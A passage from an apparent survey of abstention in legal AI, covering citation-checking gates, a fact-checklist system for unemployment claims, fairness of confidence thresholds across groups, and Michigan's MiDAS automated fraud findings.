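| Unnecessary review | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Cost at k = 1 | 21 | 22 |
| Cost at k = 5 | 95 | 60 |
| Cost at k = 10 | 187 | 107 |

The gate halves the wrong citations, and by this count it is worth using once a wrong citation costs more than about 1.1 reviews. But Demir's count leaves out the cost of a review when no listed holding is right. If the 3,720 questions have the same mix as the full set, at least 35 of every 100 end without a citation under the gate, compared with about 23 for Gemini alone. Even if every question without a citation costs a full review, the gate is cheaper once k is above about 2.

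The best system depends on k. At k = 1, Demir found that a decision model alone did nearly as well as any combination. At k = 5, for every pair of models, some combination was best. At k = 10, the best choice for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

Agreement between models is useful only if they make different mistakes, and on the *Bernal* question six models made the same one. Repeated answers from a single model are even weaker evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, tested this on statements about contracts, with the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned". They had Jev label one statement from each of 93 contracts, twelve times per statement. On 17 of the statements, Jev gave the same wrong answer every time, and for 13 of those the right answer was "not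 mentioned". Jev was right on 92% of contradictions but only 60% of unmentioned statements, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 66% and 85%. Jev's caution on CaseHOLD evidently does not carry over to contracts, so a firm should measure both error rates on its own task.

The wording of the extra option may matter too. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the option of handing a question to a stronger model. On 738 questions from general decision tests outside law, Jev took this option 1.6% of the time and for only 3 of its 40 errors. They also gave Jev activity logs with and without a summary that left out the latest change. Jev's confidence separated its right and wrong answers fairly well without the summary (AUROC 0.83), but hardly better than chance with it (0.53). A legal file whose summary omits the latest filing could cause the same problem.

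Demir tests only one way an authority can be missing, under controlled conditions. In practice, the right case may come from another jurisdiction, may no longer be good law or may not exist. Demir also set the share of questions with no right holding at 31%, so that figure does not estimate how often lawyers face this situation. The replacement holdings were chosen for their similar wording, so a few may state a rule that fits the passage after all. The text-generating models were mostly small or inexpensive and ran at low reasoning settings, so the results do not show how the strongest current models would perform.

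### Unemployment claims with facts withheld

The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment gives its staff a guide to the facts they must establish before deciding whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefits. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used this guide and Colorado law to write 250 questions for *Learning When Not to Decide*. For 56% of the questions, they withheld one to four critical facts from a complete case, so that the right answer became "inconclusive".

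In one case, an employer fires a worker for using a non-prescribed controlled substance at work. The law sets five requirements for such cases. The models reached the right decision when they had facts on all five, but standard models still decided whether the worker was eligible when the facts on one were withheld.

The researchers tested four systems with retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant legal texts along with each question. All four received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance. The table shows accuracy with a standard prompt and with more detailed instructions, which told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical facts were missing and to name those facts.

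| System | Complete cases, standard | Inconclusive cases, standard | Complete cases, detailed | Inconclusive cases, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the standard prompt, the systems identified only 15% of the inconclusive cases on average. Cases with a single missing fact were the hardest to identify. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each identified 7% of them, whereas GPT 5.2 identified 70% of the cases with four missing facts. Many of the mistakes also went against claimants. Sonnet 4.5 classified the claimant as ineligible in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

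The 15% figure is low partly because the standard prompt called for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and did not mention that a case could be inconclusive. A busy official might well word a request the same way, so the figure is a fair warning about the models' default behaviour, but it understates what they could do.

The detailed instructions, however, lowered GPT 5.2's accuracy on complete cases by 17 points. Afane and colleagues then tried five established prompting methods on the model, including step-by-step reasoning and a debate between several copies of it. With these methods, it recognised 49–64% of the inconclusive cases. Adding explicit instructions to look for gaps raised this to 84–96% but lowered accuracy on complete cases from 76–87% to 50–74%.

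### A checklist of required facts

To avoid this trade-off, Afane and colleagues built SPEC, a system that lists the required facts before it considers the outcome. It works in five steps:

1. A search component copies out the relevant passages of statutes, guidance and case law in full, without drawing any conclusions.
2. One model turns these passages into a checklist of statutory requirements, factors to consider and principles from earlier cases.
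3. Another model compares each item with the file. It marks the item as satisfied and quotes the supporting passage, or marks it as unaddressed and judges whether the gap is critical.
4. A supervising model reviews this work and can overturn it. It checks whether a missing fact follows reasonably from the stated ones and whether it could change the outcome.
5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the case. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that staff need to obtain.

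If R is the set of requirements and F the facts in the file, the gaps are

G = {r in R : F does not adequately support r}

The system should decide only when G contains nothing critical. It can decide some cases without further facts. For example, if the law disqualifies a worker only when five conditions hold, and the file shows that one of them does not, the system doesn't need facts about the other four.

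Afane and colleagues give the example of a worker who quit within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, when the local rate for the job was $32 to $38. Under the law, the decision depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected to it. The file includes the amounts and the employer's explanation that it lacked money, but not whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, which the guide also directs staff to consider. Under SPEC's rules, missing information on a required factor is a gap, so the system should request it before deciding.

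Other rules prevent SPEC from requesting too much. It accepts a statement without proof unless something else in the file contradicts it. It does not treat silence as evidence for either side. If the worker and the employer disagree about a decisive fact, it counts the disagreement as a gap for staff to resolve.

Running on Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was right on 89% of both complete and inconclusive cases. The same model with detailed instructions was right on 64% of cases overall. When a single model did the whole checklist in one pass, overall accuracy was 78%, which suggests that the checklist accounts for much of the gain and the separate checks for most of the rest. Merging the supervisor with the fact-checker reduced accuracy on inconclusive cases to 70%.

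Afane and colleagues cite a study in which real adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims, and suggest that SPEC's advantage would be greater in practice. It would be greater over the standard prompts, but not over the more cautious alternatives. If 87% of cases were inconclusive, SPEC would still score 89%, while GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions would rise from 80% to about 87%. One of the over-cautious prompting methods would reach about 90%, and a program that always answered "inconclusive" would score 87%. SPEC's real advantage is that it also decides most of the cases with complete facts correctly. Overall accuracy hardly reflects this when such cases are rare.

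The test questions were also clearer than an agency's real files, which contain vague statements, conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance people can dispute. The same team wrote the questions and designed the method, so a trial on the department's own past claims would be stronger evidence. SPEC depends on a detailed official guide, which many areas of law lack.

### Missing provisions and incomplete questions

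Sometimes a legal provision is missing rather than a fact about the case. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Case Law* with South Korean fire-safety rules. Under one decree, whether a storey counts as "windowless" depends on whether its openings exceed one-thirtieth of the floor area, but a different decree defines floor area. The researchers wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that need two linked provisions, then withheld the second provision. The right choice was then "cannot be answered", and the prompt told the models to choose it if the text did not contain the answer.

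Five models did so on 43% to 72% of the questions. GPT-4o was the most cautious, but it also declined to answer 13% of the questions when it had both provisions. Qwen3-32B declined only 4% of those but recognised just 54% of the gaps. The CaseHOLD and Colorado studies show the same trade-off. Some of the failures may be less serious than they look, because a model that ignores a gap may still give the right answer from memory. GPT-4o answered 67% of the questions correctly with no legal text, although a lawyer would still lack a source for those answers.

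Chae and colleagues also continued the pretraining of two Qwen3 models on legal text. Both became more accurate when they had all the provisions, but less likely to abstain when one was missing. A firm that chooses a model pretrained on legal text for its accuracy on complete questions could therefore end up with one that more often answers when it should abstain.

Developers can also use training to encourage abstention. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) removed the supporting passages from questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They then treated "the context is insufficient" as the better answer and trained models to prefer it. Training on similar pairs of answers from general topics improved the models' judgments most on this kind of question. These models score answers written by other models, so a developer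 would still have to show that a legal assistant trained with them abstains at the right times.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets from outside law, including questions whose context lacks a key detail. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. These two often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. As in Colorado, explicit instructions helped, but here the share of abstentions that were unwarranted did not rise markedly.

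Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones have similar difficulties. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without legal training often leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. In *LexPilot* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues asked 16 students to describe real Chinese civil cases from memory, as if consulting a legal assistant. Law students included 87% of the key facts and the others 68%. The researchers then gave three models consultations with key facts missing. The models pointed out the gap in only 4% to 7% of their responses and simply predicted the verdict in 34% to 41%.

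In the main test, ten models were told to ask a question if essential facts were missing. The best, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 0.72 at telling complete consultations from incomplete ones, where random guessing would score about 0.50. The mistakes included many unnecessary questions. Of two models trained for Chinese law, one did better than all five open general-purpose models and the other did worse than all of them, so legal training alone is a poor guide to whether a model will detect missing facts.

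The harm done by an unnecessary question depends on the setting. *Thomson* (2026) includes a test case in which a goat injures two farmhands, but the description omits the owner and the state whose law applies. The scoring penalizes failing to notice a missing fact more heavily than asking an unnecessary question, which is reasonable when the user can reply in seconds. In a benefits office, the same question might delay a payment by weeks.

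### Is abstention a procedural requirement?

Afane and colleagues argue that abstention in adjudication is a procedural requirement and "not merely a statistical tradeoff". If the evidence is insufficient, the agency has to gather more. For the worker with three absences, at k = 10 and a well-calibrated confidence of 0.95, Chow's rule accepts the denial because the expected cost of an error is half the cost of a review. Under the procedural requirement, the agency has to ask whether the worker gave notice, however many similar claims it has denied.

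The procedural view is more convincing. A claimant is entitled to a decision based on their own circumstances, and a low error rate across all claims does not justify skipping a legally decisive question. Checking for the required fact addresses the problem directly. Raising k could force a review of this claim, but it would also send many complete files to staff and still miss gaps in claims with even higher confidence.

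The statistical trade-off remains under this requirement, because a system still has to judge which facts are missing and whether they matter. It can miss a gap that matters or flag one that doesn't. SPEC failed to recognise 11% of the inconclusive cases and did not reach the right decision in 11% of the complete ones. An agency that adjusts the system to miss fewer gaps will probably ask more unnecessary questions and make claimants wait longer for their money. The agency needs to measure both kinds of error and decide how to weigh them.

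Fact-finding also has to end at some point, because an employer may never reply or the records may no longer exist. The law usually handles this through the burden of proof, so a party that has to prove a point loses on it if the evidence is lacking. Once staff have made reasonable efforts, a missing fact can therefore be a reason to decide the case rather than postpone it. A checklist for real use should record who has to prove each point and whether the agency has already asked for the evidence.

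The argument also applies only where someone has a duty to establish the facts. A researcher sorting thousands of published judgments has no such duty and usually cannot obtain more evidence, so it makes sense to choose a threshold based on the costs of errors and reviews. An agency needs a threshold as well as a checklist, because a file can contain every required fact and still raise a question on which judges would disagree.

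## Whether abstention protects all groups equally

An agency that applies the same confidence threshold to everyone can still protect some people better than others. Suppose a classifier labels 200 documents, 100 about people in each of two groups, and gets 85 right for each group. The agency accepts any label with a confidence of at least 0.80.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, right | 70 | 70 |
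| Accepted, wrong | 3 | 12 |
| Rejected, right | 15 | 15 |
| Rejected, wrong | 12 | 3 |
| Coverage | 73% | 82% |
| Selective risk | 4.1% | 14.6% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 20% |

The classifier is equally accurate for both groups, but it is more confident in its errors on group B, so four times as many of them pass the threshold as for group A. The overall selective risk of 9.7% differs from the risk for either group. Someone who compared only the rejection rates might think group B was better off, because fewer of its documents wait for review.

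Abstention can protect groups unequally even when the classifier ranks correct labels above wrong ones within each group. Suppose it gives group A's correct labels a confidence of 0.85 and its wrong ones 0.70, while group B's get 0.95 and 0.85. The ranking is perfect in both groups, but a threshold of 0.80 rejects all of group A's errors and none of group B's. Researchers therefore need to report coverage and selective risk for each group at the same threshold.

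### How abstention can widen a gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five non-legal datasets of photographs, chest X-rays, online comments and sentence pairs. They chose data in which a shortcut works for most examples but fails for some groups. For the sentence pairs, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut was the presence of negation words. Lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. The results were similar when they measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout instead of top-label probability.

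To explain this, Jones and colleagues use the margin, which is the confidence score if a prediction is correct and the negative of that score if it is wrong. A score of 0 means the prediction is a coin flip, and scores have no upper limit. At a threshold of 1, the classifier accepts correct predictions with margins above 1 and wrong ones with margins below −1.

Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average margin is 1, applying the threshold raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. If the average is −0.25, it lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, because most of the confident predictions are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric curves, stricter thresholds raise accuracy in groups that start above 50% and lower it in groups that start below.

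Few legal classifiers have an accuracy below 50% on women or young people. Accuracy that low is more likely on cases with a rare outcome, such as ECtHR cases without a violation. A classifier that nearly always predicts a violation gets most of these cases wrong, and a stricter threshold could then lower its accuracy on the ones it still answers.

### Group differences in four courts' cases

*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) divides the cases in four legal datasets into groups. Two of the datasets are slightly different versions of the ECtHR and US Supreme Court collections described earlier. The third contains 85,000 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, labelled by whether the court approved or dismissed a request. The fourth contains about 100,000 Chinese criminal cases in six bands of severity, based on the length of the prison term. Some groups are based on personal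 characteristics, such as age and gender, and others on region, language or area of law.

Santosh and Chowdhury (2025) compared confidence as well as accuracy across these groups in *Fairness Beyond Performance*. They fine-tuned small BERT-style models, some with only general pretraining and others with further pretraining on each dataset's training texts. They used top-label probability as the confidence score and averaged results over five training runs.

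The table shows their results with legal pretraining. Refinement measures ranking quality and is given as a percentage, with lower values being better. Macro-F1 is in brackets.

| Attribute | Group with the best refinement | Group with the worst refinement |
|---|---|---|
| ECtHR, applicant's age | Middle group: 9.03 (51.0) | Up to 35: 25.94 (42.9) |
| ECtHR, applicant's gender | Men: 10.39 (48.2) | Women: 12.51 (45.1) |
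| ECtHR, respondent state | Central and Eastern Europe: 10.33 (50.3) | Western and other Europe: 27.58 (43.8) |
| US, direction of decision | Conservative: 15.62 (81.8) | Liberal: 19.96 (84.3) |
| US, type of respondent | Public entity: 16.26 (81.5) | Facility: 26.03 (89.1) |
| Swiss, language | Italian: 18.50 (64.1) | French: 24.95 (71.4) |
| Swiss, area of law | Civil: 18.45 (70.1) | Public: 33.27 (56.5) |
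| Swiss, region | North-west: 17.19 (71.8) | Federation: 33.28 (62.1) |
| Chinese, region | Beijing: 22.77 (65.6) | Guangxi: 34.42 (60.5) |
| Chinese, gender | Women: 30.01 (59.6) | Men: 31.36 (59.1) |

On these figures, confidence predicts errors much less well for young ECtHR applicants than for middle-aged ones. Better classification does not ensure better ranking by confidence, since for three of the ten attributes, including Swiss language, the group with the worst refinement had the higher macro-F1 of the two.

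A shortage of training data explains only some of the differences. The smallest group had the worst refinement for five of the ten attributes. Public law, however, had the worst refinement even though it was the largest area of law in the Swiss training data. An office that finds a weak group should therefore look at the errors before assuming that more cases from that group will help.

### How far to trust the group comparisons

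Santosh and Chowdhury also conclude that well-represented groups tend to get overconfident predictions. They base this on the larger areas under those groups' risk-coverage curves, such as 7.53 for men and 1.41 for women on ECtHR cases. But these areas, like those in the 2024 study, appear to be sums over cases rather than averages, since the area for men in the Chinese data is 1,886.90. A group with twice as many cases would then have about twice the area, even if the classifier treated both groups identically.

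Group size accounts for much of the difference. In the Chinese data, the men's area is 12.5 times the women's, and the training set contains 12.2 times as many men. In the ECtHR data, the areas differ by a factor of 5.3 and the group sizes by about 3.4. The test sets may have a different mix, so an exact correction would need their group sizes. Any remaining difference could come from error rates, confidence or both. Like the 2024 study, this study reports no calibration measure that could show overconfidence.

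The refinement figures do not have this size problem, but some are based on few cases. In the ECtHR training set, 839 of 9,000 cases have an applicant known to be 35 or younger. At the same rate, the test set would have about 93 such cases. Even if the classifier were wrong on 5% of them for each article, refinement would depend on about five errors per article. The study reports no margins of error, so the large gap by age is worth investigating but is not a reliable estimate.

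Earlier results on the same data add to the doubt. In 2022, Chalkidis and colleagues used the same pretrained model and reported a macro-F1 of 60.6 for women and 54.4 for men, whereas the 2025 score was higher for men. The gap between the two groups of respondent states was 21.5 points in 2022 and 6.5 in 2025.

The group labels are also approximate. Chalkidis and colleagues inferred gender from pronouns and titles in the facts, and marked it as unknown in 37% of the ECtHR training cases, including cases with several applicants. Neither study reports scores for the unknown group.

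It is also unclear how much the gaps depend on the choice of confidence score. Santosh and colleagues found that dropout scores ranked ECtHR predictions better than top-label probability did, but they did not compare applicants by age or gender. Dropout might help every group equally, or it might mainly help groups whose scores were already good.

Santosh and Chowdhury recommend legal pretraining for reducing disparities. It improved refinement in 34 of the 37 groups, all except three small ones: ECtHR applicants aged up to 35, those over 65, and facilities in the US cases. But the spread in refinement between groups, recalculated from the published group results, grew for six of the ten attributes. Developers can therefore expect legal pretraining to improve ranking for most groups, but not necessarily to narrow the gaps between them.

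### Training methods meant to reduce bias

Santosh and Chowdhury tested six training methods designed to make a model work equally well across groups. The simplest, balanced sampling, puts the same number of cases from each group into every training batch. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. Adversarial removal trains a second classifier to predict the group, and trains the model to make that prediction fail. The other three penalise differences between groups in the model's losses or internal features.

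Six methods and ten attributes give 60 comparisons with ordinary training. A gap here is the standard deviation across groups.

| Change compared with ordinary training | Comparisons out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Wider gap in macro-F1 | 31 |
| Wider gap in area | 53 |
| Wider gap in refinement | 27 |
| Worse average refinement | 52 |

The area figures are weaker evidence than they seem for the study's conclusion that these methods often make reliability gaps worse. The areas grow with group size, so a method that makes ranking equally worse for every group also widens the gap in area. Balanced sampling by gender in the Chinese data raised the average area by 24% and the gap by 23%, as one would expect if both groups got worse in about the same proportion.

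The methods had a more balanced effect on the gap in refinement, which they were about as likely to narrow as to widen, but they usually made average refinement worse. The published tables show a wider gap in 32 comparisons, but three of their baselines do not match the study's own group results. The two for the US Supreme Court come from the model without legal pretraining, and the gap for Swiss languages should be 2.66, not 1.66. The table above corrects these baselines, which reduces the count to 27.

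The gap between groups can also narrow while results get worse for everyone. Adversarial removal cut the ECtHR gender gap from 1.06 to 0.03, but average refinement rose from 11.45 to 13.90, so confidence became a worse guide to errors for both men and women.

Jones and colleagues had more success with group DRO, which brought the groups' accuracies closer together on their five datasets. Abstention then improved accuracy in all groups at similar rates. On the legal data, group DRO narrowed the refinement gap for seven of the ten attributes but worsened average refinement for eight. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that such methods did poorly in their tests because legal datasets combine uneven groups, uneven labels and changes over time.

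### Separate thresholds and fairness checks

An office can set a different threshold for each group without changing the model. In the opening example, suppose a stricter threshold for group B accepts 45 right labels and 2 wrong ones. Group B's selective risk falls from 14.6% to 4.3%, about the same as group A's, but its rejection rate rises from 18% to 53%, compared with 27% for group A. In this example, the office can equalise either the accuracy of accepted labels or the chance of a review, but not both.

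Chow's rule is a reason to calibrate the scores separately for each group. If errors and reviews cost the same in both groups, the office can then apply one threshold to the calibrated scores. This way, the office accepts the same maximum risk of error for each person, though selective risk and rejection rates can still differ between the groups.

Separate calibration needs enough labelled cases in every group. Certifying a 5% error rate takes 59 error-free cases, which could be most of the young applicants in the ECtHR test set. The office must also know each person's group when a document arrives. A rule that openly depends on gender or race may itself be unlawful, so the office needs legal advice first.

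Lenders and colleagues built IFAC (Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier), a system for tabular data that looks for unfair predictions as well as uncertain ones. It first searches for subgroups that receive unfavourable predictions unusually often. In their example, a rule predicts low income with 90% confidence for Black people with a master's degree, compared with 40% for other people with the same degree. For each person in such a subgroup, the system then compares the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group.

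IFAC uses separate confidence thresholds for predictions that pass and fail this check:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the fairness check | Accept | Send to a person |
| Fails the fairness check | Send to a person | Reverse the label |

The reviewer sees why the system flagged a prediction, which a low confidence score alone does not explain. Reversing a label automatically is harder to defend in law, because a suspicious pattern among similar people does not establish the facts of this person's case. An office should therefore also send the predictions that the system would reverse to a reviewer. The method would need adapting to court documents, where the legally relevant differences are in the text rather than in a few columns of data.

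Checks on broad groups can miss smaller ones, such as young women from one region. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for this and argues that confidence-based abstention falls disproportionately on small subgroups. It proposes checking every subgroup in the data and abstaining only where the evidence rules out any consistent prediction, so that the classifier wouldn't abstain merely because a group is small. But a legal office may have good reason to review such cases anyway, since there is little evidence that the classifier works for those groups.

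### When more reviews help a group and when they harm it

A group can be harmed or helped when a model abstains more often on its cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses abstention under UK law, using credit decisions and predictions of reoffending as examples. If a lender's data contain few people from a minority, its model may abstain more often on their applications. These applicants then wait longer and depend more on the judgment of an individual loan officer.

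The abstention rule applies to everyone and does not mention race or sex. Under the Equality Act 2010, it can still be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the lender cannot show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The lender would have to explain why less harmful options, such as recalibration, separate thresholds or showing the prediction with a warning, were not enough. Sargeant and colleagues consider the warning legally safer than abstention but are unsure whether it leads to better decisions.

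They assume that a person makes every decision, with or without the classifier's prediction. In document classification, often no one reviews accepted labels. Rejected documents then get extra scrutiny because they go to a person, so the group with fewer rejections may be the disadvantaged one, like group B in the opening example.

The stricter threshold for group B sends 35 more documents to review, 10 of which the model mislabelled. This reduces final errors only if the reviewers get fewer than 10 of those 35 wrong. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides of a model's recommendations were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged, so an office should measure reviewers' error rates for each group.

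Whether a label favours the claimant also matters. A benefit claimant gains little from waiting while someone checks a correct "eligible" label, but a review of a wrong "ineligible" label may restore a payment. An agency can reduce the burden of delay by accepting favourable labels at lower confidence and reviewing more of the unfavourable ones. It would have to account for the cost of wrongly paid benefits when it sets the lower threshold.

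For a researcher who studies published judgments, the main risk is a distorted sample. If the classifier rejects cases from one region more often and nobody labels them later, that region will be underrepresented in the results. The researcher can correct for this by reviewing the rejected cases, or at least a random sample of them from each region.

Public bodies in the UK have a further duty to investigate possible bias. In *Bridges*, a case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues argue that the duty applies when a body buys a system as well as when it uses one. A UK court or agency should therefore ask the supplier for coverage, selective risk and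 calibration by group before it buys a legal classifier. Once the system is in use, the court or agency should check waiting times and final errors by group.

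## Deploying a legal classifier with and without a reject option

An office that uses a classifier without a reject option has to check the labels in another way, such as having people read every label, checking a sample, or waiting for complaints. Experiments on legal text provide direct evidence for some of the risks, but the best-documented harm comes from a government system that did not classify text.

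### What can go wrong when a classifier must always answer

If users see only the labels, they cannot tell a reliable one from a guess. In Saka's ECtHR results, the tuned system was wrong on about 3% of the cases it accepted, but the published averages imply that it would have been wrong on about 15% of those it rejected. Without abstention, all of these labels would have looked the same. Showing the confidence score beside each label would reveal the same difference, but users would have to look at the score and act on it.

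A classifier without a reject option must label every document, including those that fit none of its labels. One trained on the 14 SCOTUS issue areas will assign an issue area to an apartment lease. Demir's CaseHOLD test is direct evidence of this risk, because the models often chose a holding when none was right, even though they could answer "none". Without that option, they would have been wrong on every such question. There is less evidence about how classifiers handle whole documents of an unfamiliar kind.

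A classifier can also repeat one mistake on thousands of similar documents, in every office that uses it, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a deadline gets only their own files wrong. The evidence for harm on this scale comes by analogy from automated systems that apply fixed rules.

Finally, staff don't know which outputs to check. If 140 of 1,000 labels are wrong and staff have time to check 200 at random, they will find about 28 of the errors. Saka's results are direct evidence that confidence scores can select cases for review better than chance. The evidence on whether reviewers then correct the errors comes mostly from outside document classification. Afane and colleagues cite research in which people could override a system's mistakes, but only when the system gave clear signals of uncertainty.

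### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. One of its tasks was to find people who had claimed benefits by fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in a December 2020 opinion, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*:

1. MiDAS compared the records of employers and claimants and flagged discrepancies.
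2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. It found fraud if the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. It also found fraud if the claimant chose certain answers, even alongside a denial of any intent to give false information.
4. It demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

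Some of the discrepancies came from averaging. The agency spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over every week in it, as described in an earlier opinion of the same U.S. District Court. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the seven weeks without work, so a truthful report of no income in those weeks would look false.

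Fraud requires intent, but the system could not assess it. The agency demanded that one plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. It found fraud because she had not answered a questionnaire in her online account, which she said she had not known about.

The state later reviewed the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

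| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages come to about 44,000 reversed findings, about 34,000 of which the computer had made alone. The better-known figure of more than 20,000 people comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had checked 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong in 93% of the cases reviewed. The later totals count cases rather than people, and one person could have several cases.

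In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. The error was in labelling these cases as fraud, which triggered the penalty.

The appeals were an early warning that the system's fraud findings were unreliable. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* reports, citing the state's auditor general, that appeals upheld only 8% of the computer's fraud findings and reversed or dismissed 64%. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the same audit showed a backlog of appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Not all of these appeals concerned fraud, but the system had clearly shifted some of the review from the agency to the appeal judges. That review missed everyone who did not appeal, including people who never saw the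 notice.

The agency's policy director said he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice, according to a 2021 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's head switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often.

The courts have settled little, given the scale of the errors. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state if they proved it had taken their property without due process. Grant Bauserman had protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still intercepted his tax refund. It later declared its finding void and returned the money.

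According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), the case ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, and a court approved it in January 2024. The group is small partly because of a time limit. It could include only people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

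In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune because they had not violated any clearly established law. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, and the claim about automatic decisions was not part of the appeal.

MiDAS applied fixed rules to wage records and questionnaire answers rather than classifying text, and the district court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It produced no confidence score, so the agency could not have solved the problem by raising a threshold. The agency could have made the system abstain when a fact was missing, by sending every unanswered questionnaire to an investigator. Afane and colleagues also read the case as one in which the system had no way to detect that it lacked information.

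The Michigan case shows what can happen when an automated system makes decisions without the necessary facts, repeats its errors and leaves people to find them on appeal. It does not show how often a legal text classifier would be wrong, or that a confidence score would have flagged the false accusations. A classifier trained on the agency's past findings might have repeated the same errors with high confidence.

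Human review was probably affordable. The 40,195 computer-only cases were spread over about 22 months, or roughly 90 per working day. If each took an hour to review, about a dozen full-time investigators could have handled them. The investigators would also have needed to do more than repeat the computer's steps.

### Reviewers who can change the answer

Investigators were involved in 22,589 of the Michigan cases, and the state still reversed 44% of the fraud findings in those cases. These cases may have differed from the others, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the investigators helped. But the 44% reversal rate does show that involving a person is not enough. The 2020 opinion gives one likely reason. Staff applied the same rules as the computer, and those rules required a finding of fraud if a claimant had not replied.

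Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. CSG, a consultant to the agency, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions, which an examiner would then review. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a proposal and not to accept one, which would have given busy examiners a reason to accept. An office that wants independent review should make rejecting a proposal as easy as accepting it.

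It should also record who made each decision. In the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the computer's log marked the steps as "batch", its term for automatic changes, and showed them occurring within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Even reviewers with enough authority may rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions, which is called automation bias. Others dismiss good suggestions. Both tendencies matter for abstention because the reviewer of a rejected document often sees the label that the classifier would have given. If the reviewer copies that label every time, the reviewer's error rate e equals the classifier's error rate on the rejected documents, and the office pays for the reviews without preventing any errors.

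Research on how to present a suggestion is mixed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), cites studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and others in which checkable evidence made them less likely to. Saka notes a similar division over conformal label sets. One paper warns that giving the sets to reviewers does not automatically improve their decisions, while another found people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets.

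An office can test whether seeing the classifier's label affects its reviewers' accuracy by hiding the label on a random half of the rejected documents. If reviewers are more accurate without the label, the office should show it only after they have decided.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt collection cases each year. Defendants respond in only 6% of such cases, so the court's review is often the only check.

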